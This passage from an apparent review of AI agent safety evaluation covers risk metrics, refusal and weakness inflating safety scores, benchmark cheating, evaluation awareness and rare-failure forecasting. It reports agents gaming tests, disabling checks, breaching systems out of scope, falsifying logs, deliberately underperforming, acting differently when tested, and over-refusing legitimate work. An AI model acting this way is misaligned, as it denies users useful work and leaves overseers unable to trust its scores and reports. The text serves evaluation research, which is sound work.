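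Nobody seems to have published an equivalent figure for Petri. *ANCHOR* (2026), which audits command-line agents that take real actions in a live environment, rated the same models as far more harmful than Petri did. But ANCHOR also uses a specially trained auditor model, and the paper attributes what remained of the gap after further tests to the auditor and the design around it, so the comparison doesn't show that simulated tools make agents look safer. It does show that a low audit score can reflect a weak auditor.

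### Probability and severity

Engineers often define risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. Rabanser and colleagues apply this definition to agents that violate constraints while working on legitimate tasks. For each of $N$ runs, a model judge lists the violations, $v_i$. Compliance is the share of runs with none:

$$S_{\text{comp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[v_i = \emptyset].$$

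Each run with a violation then gets a weight $w_i$ according to its worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The severity measure averages these weights over the runs with violations only, and subtracts the result from 1:

$$S_{\text{harm}} = 1 - E[w_i \mid v_i \ne \emptyset].$$

The safety score combines the two, so that a higher score means less risk:

$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - (1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}}).$$

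Because the denominators differ, $S_{\text{harm}}$ can be misleading on its own. Suppose an agent commits three low-severity violations and one high-severity violation in 100 runs, which gives it an $S_{\text{harm}}$ of 0.56. If its developers eliminate the three low-severity violations, $S_{\text{harm}}$ falls to 0, although the agent has become safer. $R_{\text{saf}}$ correctly rises, from about 0.98 to 0.99.

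Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to the corrected τ-bench airline tasks with four constraints. The agent had to avoid unauthorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, verify the customer's identity, and resist attempts to get around the policy. The newest leading models violated constraints much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or medium severity. The judge may have missed some violations, just as the judges in Im's study missed forbidden changes.

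Two agents can have the same safety score and cause very different losses. Suppose agents A and B each handle 10,000 requests. Agent A sometimes gives a customer a small credit that the policy forbids, while agent B occasionally sends a large refund to the wrong account.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with a violation | 4% | 1% |
| Severity weight | 0.25 | 1 |
| $S_{\text{comp}}$ | 0.96 | 0.99 |
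| $S_{\text{harm}}$ | 0.75 | 0 |
| $R_{\text{saf}}$ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Loss per violation | $20 | $20,000 |
| Total loss | $8,000 | $2,000,000 |

Agent B even looks better on compliance. The safety scores are equal because the scale counts a high-severity violation as only four times as bad as a low-severity one, even though the losses differ by a factor of a thousand.

Measuring severity in dollars would fix this example but not the underlying problem. Agent A costs the airline an average of 80 cents per request, but so would an agent that loses $80,000 once in 100,000 requests. The airline can budget for a steady stream of small credits, but a smaller company might not survive a single $80,000 loss. A test of 1,000 runs would also have about a 99% chance of missing that loss.

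This is why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. If safety were a fourth equal part of that score, a fall in safety from 1.00 to 0.99 would lower the total by only 0.0025, and a rise of 0.01 in the agent's predictability would cancel it. The researchers treat any fall in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

The same objection applies to $R_{\text{saf}}$, which gives agents A and B the same score. A count of violations at each level of severity, which the researchers also publish, is more informative. OpenAI similarly counted high-severity warnings in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. Aviation regulators go further and set limits on the worst events. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic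 error per billion flight hours.

A count of incidents still has to be divided by some measure of how much the agent was used. Pan and colleagues mention hours of work and tool calls as possibilities. An agent that makes 500 tool calls in a run has many more chances to do damage than one that makes five, so incidents per run and incidents per call could rank the two agents differently.

### When weakness or refusal looks like safety

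An agent can get a good safety score because it recognises harm and avoids it, because it is too weak to finish the harmful task, or because it refuses nearly everything. A weak agent may become dangerous when its developers upgrade the model. An agent that refuses nearly everything is useless, and an attack may overcome its refusals, as happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows how an agent that does nothing would score on each test.

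| Test | Measure | Denominator | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Harm score | All harmful tasks | 0%, the best possible |
| AgentDojo | Attack success rate | 629 pairs of task and attacker's goal | 0%, the best possible |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Completion under policy | 375 tasks | About 0%, the worst possible |
| Petri | Average concern, from 1 to 10 | All audit conversations | Probably close to 1, the best possible |

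Models' limited capabilities affected the results of all three older benchmarks. On AgentDojo, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues think this may be because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection had worked. On AgentHarm, GPT-3.5 Turbo did less harm than GPT-4o partly because it made up tool inputs and called tools in the wrong order.

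In ST-WebAgentBench, the share of completed tasks without a violation made the weakest agent look the safest. That agent, WebVoyager, completed 12.8% of tasks, and 10.3% without a violation, so about 80% of its completed tasks were clean, compared with just under 60% for each of the other two agents. Levy and colleagues explain that WebVoyager seldom reached the points where the rules applied. A company that looked only at the share of clean completions would have chosen the least capable agent.

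More capable models can also score better on safety. In Rabanser and colleagues' airline test, the most capable models complied best, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Some of the improvement in "safety" may therefore be better arithmetic. Customers still benefit from that, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent would skip an identity check under pressure. Evaluators can check for this problem by comparing models' safety scores with their scores on general ability. If the two are closely correlated, positively or negatively, the safety score adds little information beyond the capability score.

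The simplest remedy is to report usefulness and harm together. An attack success rate of 1% is impressive for an agent that completes 90% of its ordinary tasks, but not for one that completes 5%. Both should be measured on the same configuration, because a safeguard that blocks attacks may also block legitimate work. Debenedetti and colleagues found that one detector raised so many false alarms that it significantly reduced the agent's usefulness.

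Refusals need a similar check. Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than those of Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably false alarms, but the same drop could come from letting more harmful requests through. An evaluator needs separate block rates for harmful and harmless requests to tell the difference. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 has a separate section on inappropriately uncooperative behaviour, so a model can't do well on the audit just by refusing.

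Evaluators can also test ability separately. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo can give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user task. Suppose one agent completes 40% of these goals when a user asks for them, and attackers succeed against it 10% of the time. Another completes 90% and has an attack success rate of 15%. The second agent's attack success rate is higher, but it is only a sixth of that agent's completion rate, compared with a quarter for the first. This test can underestimate ability, because an agent may refuse a harmful goal even when its user requests it. Agents mostly don't refuse the harmless versions of AgentHarm's tasks, but those versions differ slightly from the harmful tasks they stand in for.

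An agent can also fail a harmful task that it is able to do, without openly refusing. On AgentHarm, GPT-4o sometimes began a task and then sent a respectful message where the user had wanted an insulting one. This lowered the harm score, and evaluators can find the reason only by reading the log.

To assess the risk of serious misuse, developers can test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which hasn't been trained to refuse. Anthropic used this method to test agents' ability to run political or commercial influence campaigns. The helpful-only version of Opus 5 was well below the ability needed to run a campaign by itself, and the fully trained version refused the tasks, so there were two separate reasons to expect little harm. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its scale for harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls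 this result inconclusive because the test appears too easy for current models and uses simulated people as targets. If the result reflects real ability, Mythos 5.1's safety on such tasks depends much more on its refusals than Opus 5's did.

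## Agents that exploit or recognise the test

The measures described so far rest on the assumption that an agent treats a test much as it would treat real work. Reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by a route the test's designers did not intend, breaks this assumption and mostly inflates measures of quality. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also break it and may make an agent look safer than it is.

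### A database that stored nothing

Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells a case that the computer scientist Ion Stoica described at a conference. A coding agent sped up a key-value store (a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request) about sixfold. The new program passed its tests but no longer stored anything. The agent had detected a pattern in the test values, so its program calculated the values the benchmark expected.

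Stoica and his colleagues use the term "requirement gap" for the difference between what people want and what they write down. Here, nobody had written that the database must keep what users give it. They use "model gap" for the difference between test conditions and real ones. Here, the test values were predictable, while real ones are not. Random test values would have exposed this program, but they would not expose one that loses everything when the computer restarts, unless someone had also thought to require that data survive a restart.

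Whether the agent cheated depends on the definition. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), count as cheating any solution that exploits a gap between what evaluators meant a task to measure and how they built it. The database agent clearly cheated by that definition. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, explains that a score's validity depends on the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reserves the word for actions that fall outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. The database agent is harder to classify under that definition because it broke no stated rule.

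### How often agents cheat

Published rates of cheating range from a fraction of one percent to more than half of all runs, partly because evaluators count different things and partly because some design tasks to provoke cheating. Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search CAISI's stored logs for runs in which an agent had passed by cheating. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, agents passed in 0.3% of logs by finding answers or walkthroughs online. On SWE-bench Verified, agents passed in 0.1% of logs by consulting later versions of the code, and in 0.2% by disabling checks. The rate was 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where some agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the specified flaw. These figures are lower bounds.

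These cheating rates are also shares of all runs, so their effect on a score depends on how many runs pass. A cheating rate of 4.8% accounts for 6% of passes if agents pass 80% of the time, but 24% if they pass 20% of the time.

AISI tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. All five models made such attempts. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These attempts did not necessarily raise any published score, because AISI also reviews transcripts by hand. AISI says that, to its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in the capability results it reports.

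At least 16% of successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more involved cheating, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's report. Honest successes are rarer on hard tasks, which raises this share even if agents don't try to cheat more often.

It isn't clear that more capable models cheat more. NIST cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable ones generally cheated more often. AISI found no such trend among the five models it tested, and thinks that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. An agent can pass an impossible task only by cheating, which makes cheating easy to count but also means that the rates don't carry over to ordinary work.

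Evaluators can also plant a forbidden shortcut, often called a honeypot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one built from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a test of offensive hacking. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. These results come from unusually difficult problems, and the models ran without the safeguards they have in normal use.

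### Scores with and without the cheating

METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs that involved cheating.

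| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models.

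Each treatment rests on an assumption about what the agent would have done without the shortcut. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 runs honestly, passes 10 by cheating and fails 40. Its score is 50% if the cheating runs count as failures, 60% if they count as successes, and 56% (50/90) if the evaluator discards them. Counting them as failures assumes that the agent could not have done those tasks honestly, which may be too harsh, because agents can cheat on tasks they are able to do. Discarding them assumes that the agent would have passed those tasks as often as the rest, which is too generous if it cheats mainly on the hard ones. In Sol's case, discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks, the kind that determine a long time horizon.

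Tasks that are impossible by accident can also lead agents to cheat. AISI once misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it, and the model under test persisted until its attempts to reach AISI's own evaluation systems set off a security alert. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation in which some tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. METR studied only agents involved in the incident, so this is not a general rate of falsification. But the finding does mean that a log is weaker evidence if the agent could have altered it.

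### How training can teach a model to please its grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the intended goal. Training then favours neither model. When the grader makes mistakes, the approval-seeking model scores higher, so training should favour it.

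The experiment behind that summary tried to measure this tendency, which the researchers call reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the Python language, while another party, such as the developer, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers calculated

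$$\text{Grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Here $f$ is the use of list comprehensions, $G_f$ means that the grader rewards them, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the developer prefers the alternative. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points. Any shared tendency to use comprehensions cancels out. The developer is given the opposite preference because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might infer that users want the same thing, and write comprehensions to satisfy them.

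The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that had no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. The gap stayed near zero when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, so a general increase in obedience does not explain the growth.

The same method also worked for honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then can't finish the task without it. Whether the model had learned that graders reward honesty or task completion affected the late version's honesty far more than the early version's. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

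Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to reward-hack. One, based on gpt-oss-120b, had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap rose much less for another, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned the hacking less thoroughly.

The o3 result comes from one run of an older model, so it doesn't show how common reward-seeking is in today's products. Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking. An agent may reward hack by skipping difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without regard to the grader, while a reward-seeking model may behave well under a good grader. But a reward-seeking model can also score well on a safety test because honesty appears to be rewarded there, then behave differently where nobody is grading.

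### Detecting evaluation awareness

The most direct way to find out whether a model recognises tests is to ask it. Researchers can ask the model after a run whether the run was a test, or have it classify transcripts as coming from tests or from real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) explains that leading models classify transcripts with accuracy well above chance, but that a correct answer afterwards doesn't show that the model had recognised the test while working on it.

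Developers more often have a model judge search the agent's reasoning for statements that it is in a test. This misses any recognition that the agent doesn't write down. AISI compared both methods on two Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, so counting only those would have suggested that awareness was declining.

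Researchers also try to detect test awareness from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Donnelly and colleagues tested how well this works by training a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried ten simple classifiers and two other families of methods, but none reliably predicted the sign from activations before it appeared. The result mainly concerns exam-like cues. When its instructions identified it as a model that uses the sign, the model added it to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to at most 0.2% of its runs on two agentic safety tests.

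Models have recently recognised agentic safety tests at high rates. The table combines three sets of results. The first is from Apollo Research's contribution to OpenAI's system card. The second is from a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), which compared an OpenAI safety test called Respecting Warnings with similar real coding work. The third is from Anthropic's internal audit, which cheema discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

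| Setting | Models | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage | GPT-5.5, "xhigh" effort | Mention in reasoning | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage | GPT-6 Astra, "xhigh" effort | Mention in reasoning | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Mention in reasoning | 50.6% |
| Respecting Warnings | Six OpenAI models | Mention in reasoning | 57.0% to 83.7% |
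| Similar real work | The same six | Mention in reasoning | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| Anthropic's audit | Claude Opus 5 | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | 32% |
| Anthropic's audit | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | 43% |

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because Astra often mentioned being in a test and Apollo had three days for testing.

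### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model can remark that a task looks artificial and then do what it would have done anyway. OpenAI therefore separates metagaming, which is reasoning about how graders or monitors will treat a run, from oversight gaming, which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Another model reads the reasoning to distinguish the two, but OpenAI acknowledges that its verdicts don't establish what caused the behaviour. Similarly, cheema complains that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, even though the scale in Anthropic's audit is supposed to identify runs in which that awareness shaped a choice.

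Changing what the model knows while keeping the task the same gives stronger evidence. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task with a planted shortcut, with and without a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. It also doesn't measure how often Fable 5.2 recognises a test without being told. Still, Fable 5.2 also cheated on a Terminal-Bench task whose flaws nobody had planted, so its low cheating rates on honeypots may understate its tendency to cheat.

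Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the other direction on Respecting Warnings, a test in which the agent meets a barrier, such as an access error, and should not work around it. All six models did worse in the test than in comparable real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed the test's purpose, but in 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, presumably because a model that mistakes a warning for an attacker's text has a reason to ignore it. The researchers did not control what the models guessed, and they matched tests to real cases only approximately. But the result is consistent with *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), which argues that different kinds of awareness affect behaviour differently, so a single combined rate is a poor guide.

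Awareness of being tested could also make an agent look more dangerous than it is. When AISI tested whether Astra would attack targets outside its assignment, the model often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced its behaviour. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the test is weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. That isn't very reassuring, because in earlier security incidents, according to AISI, other models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds.

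Capability scores can also be too low because a model deliberately underperforms. In one case that Kirgis and colleagues collected, o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions, and that it should therefore answer some incorrectly.

According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, suppressing the model's internal representation of tests made it cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Ordinary tests may therefore understate its willingness to help malicious users. However, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) finds that the same neurons carry both evaluation awareness and refusal, so intervening on them may weaken refusals directly rather than by changing whether the model thinks it is being tested.

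Researchers can avoid that problem by editing the written reasoning, but the results conflict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews one study that found little effect on open-weight reasoning models and another in which stating awareness of the test made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. The size of the effect probably depends on the model and the test. Donnelly and colleagues also cite evidence that models trained on information about how evaluators design tests can score as safer without mentioning a test, so excluding runs that mention one may not remove the bias.

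### Remedies and their limits

Hidden test cases are a defence against programs like the database that stored nothing. Lorica recommends keeping some cases out of the agent's development loop, so it can't tailor its solution to all of them. Hiding them isn't always enough, since METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol trying to extract information about a hidden test suite. If the hidden cases come from the same incomplete requirements as the visible ones, they will also miss the same faults.

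Clearer rules help. In AISI's test, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't address internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. But an agent's behaviour under explicit rules is weaker evidence of how it will act on the vague instructions people often give. Evaluators can also block access. NIST reports that when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%. Some of that drop may have come from losing legitimate material, and blocking the web makes a test less like jobs that require web access.

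More realistic environments should make tests harder to recognise, and agents currently mention testing less often when the environment replays real tasks, but this may not last. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that each generation of models is better at noticing inconsistent tool results and synthetic data, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Simulations built from real conversations can also be recognised if a simulated tool gives an inconsistent reply.

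Evaluators can search the logs for both problems, and CAISI recommends using AI tools to do so, since spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. But the agent's own account is unreliable. AISI found that models often didn't reason about their cheating, and when questioned afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information. An agent may also disguise the result. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes an agent that accidentally saw the correct answer to a task, then widened its stated margin of error so that its own answer wouldn't look suspiciously precise.

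Where doubtful runs remain, evaluators can report results with and without them. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra produced 53% fewer serious warnings than Sol on the full set and about 57% fewer on the tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, so stated awareness doesn't seem to explain the difference. The comparison can't rule out an effect from unstated awareness. It is also less reliable if the doubtful runs differ from the others, and they may be concentrated in the tasks most likely to elicit misbehaviour.

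## Forecasting how often failures will occur

OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks draws its tasks from ordinary work, which is unusual for a safety test. Evaluators more often choose cases because they are difficult, and the failure rate on such cases poorly predicts how often an agent will fail in use.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has both kinds of figure for one model. OpenAI built one test from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly. GPT-5.5 produced forbidden content in 17.8% of the harassment cases. On conversations that broadly represent recent ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns would break the harassment policy, a rate about 300 times lower. Both figures can be correct. If situations of type $s$ make up a share $w_s$ of real use, and the agent fails in a share $p_s$ of them, the failure rate in use is

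$$r = \sum_s w_s\,p_s.$$

A difficult test estimates the failure rate $p_s$ in a few hard situations, but the overall failure rate in use also depends on how often each situation occurs, $w_s$. Suppose an airline agent wrongly cancels the ticket in 18% of conversations where the customer lies about the booking date and pleads. If one conversation in 400 is like this, the error occurs in 0.045% of all conversations. The same agent would have a higher error rate at an airline with more dishonest customers.

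Choosing hard cases can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against known jailbreaks (prompts designed to overcome a model's refusals) that had been generated to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse on them. The size of an improvement on hard cases may also not carry over to ordinary work. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that although Sol often attacked the honeypot in ExploitGym and Astra never did, Astra's misbehaviour in OpenAI's "realistic work environments" was only two to three times rarer than Sol's.

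### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

Difficult tests are still the right way to find out what can go wrong, because one confirmed case shows that a failure is possible, however the evaluator found it. Pan and colleagues recommend borrowing accelerated testing from engineering, in which testers deliberately create the conditions that cause failures. For an agent, these could include corrupted memory, faulty tools or web pages that contain traps. Testers can then check, before a customer is affected, whether the company would notice the failure and recover from it.

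To estimate how often a failure will occur, the evaluator needs a sample that resembles real use, or at least needs to know how the sample differs from it. A search that keeps adjusting a prompt until the model misbehaves provides neither. It can find a failure so rare that no user will ever trigger it, and miss a common one because it tried the wrong kinds of prompt.

### What a clean test can rule out

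Suppose an evaluator does have a representative sample, and the agent never fails. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

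$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. At 100,000 runs a day, that would be 300 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show this. The evaluator would need 300,000 clean runs to bring the limit down to one failure a day at the same volume. A single failure in $n$ runs raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, or 0.47% for a thousand runs.

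The bound also holds only if the grader detects every failure. If it detects only a share $d$ of them, the bound becomes $3/(dn)$. If the grader misses half of all failures, a thousand runs with none flagged are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%.

Runs are often not independent. An evaluator might collect a thousand runs by repeating 50 tasks 20 times each. If the task alone determines whether the agent fails, the repeats add no information, and the limit is about 6% instead of 0.3%. Real tests usually fall between these extremes.

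Failures in use can cluster too. If a change to the booking system causes errors in every copy of the agent on the same afternoon, an airline that expected 300 errors a day might get none for weeks and then thousands at once. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, which also weakens safeguards in which one agent reviews another. If an agent and its reviewer each make a certain mistake in 1% of runs, and their mistakes are independent, both will make it in about 1 in 10,000 runs. If they misread the policy in the same way, both could make it in close to 1 in 100.

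A sample can also be unrepresentative because the test customers are more polite than real ones or because the agent recognises the test. Even a good sample becomes outdated when the model, prompt, tools or policy change, and whatever the change affects needs retesting. Developers can also spoil a sample by repairing the agent after each failure and rerunning the same thousand tasks until all of them pass. The clean result then mostly shows that they repaired those failures.

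### Extrapolating to rarer behaviour

The bound uses only whether each run failed, so a run that nearly failed counts the same as one that came nowhere near failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses more of the available information by estimating each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response will show the unwanted behaviour. In a small test, a model might refuse two queries every time, even though one has a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting a harmful answer and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance.

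Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. The method forecasts how extreme they will be. It first converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the tail becomes a straight line:

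$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b.$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set, extend the line to a larger $n$, and convert the result back into a probability.

Suppose the most dangerous query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the most dangerous in a thousand has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend holds, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The most dangerous query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about one in 460, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about one in 60. A developer could therefore predict a serious problem from a test that produced no failures.

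Even if no single query is dangerous, small probabilities add up. The chance of at least one bad response to $n$ queries is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

With 500,000 queries that each have a probability of one in 100,000, this chance is more than 99%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make each forecast, and checked it against 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were that close.

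The average error was much larger, about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Many of those probably concerned tiny probabilities, because the average absolute difference was less than 0.02. Underestimating the risk can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method did so in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

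Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled up to 500 full responses per query and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also forecast how often different system prompts would make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, rising to 14 on questions where no prompt in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than not.

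The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, and its largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold. Applying it to agents would also take a lot of compute. Running each of 1,000 tasks a hundred times requires 100,000 full runs, and a hundred runs per task are still too few to distinguish a failure probability of one in a thousand from one in a million. Evaluators could reduce the number of runs by dropping the tasks that look safest early on, since only the highest probabilities enter the forecast. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another way to estimate small elicitation probabilities, which could then be used in this extrapolation.

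### Replaying past conversations with a new model

A developer with millions of users can get representative cases more directly, by replaying past conversations using an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes this method, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

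The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations and use software to remove identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. A model judge, GPT-5 Thinking, then labels any misbehaviour in each reply from a fixed list of known kinds. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast rate for that kind. After the release, the researchers use the same judge and instructions to label real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

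The study used about 1.3 million conversations from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours, including sexual content and lying about a tool's results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers publicly registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, so they couldn't adjust the forecasts to match.

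The replayed conversations also look realistic to the model. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed transcripts and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with nearly all of those from traditional evaluations.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The most basic question for a release decision is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%), and OpenAI's test of difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). These cases all concern forbidden content, because the difficult prompts don't cover deceptive behaviour. Across all tracked behaviours, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

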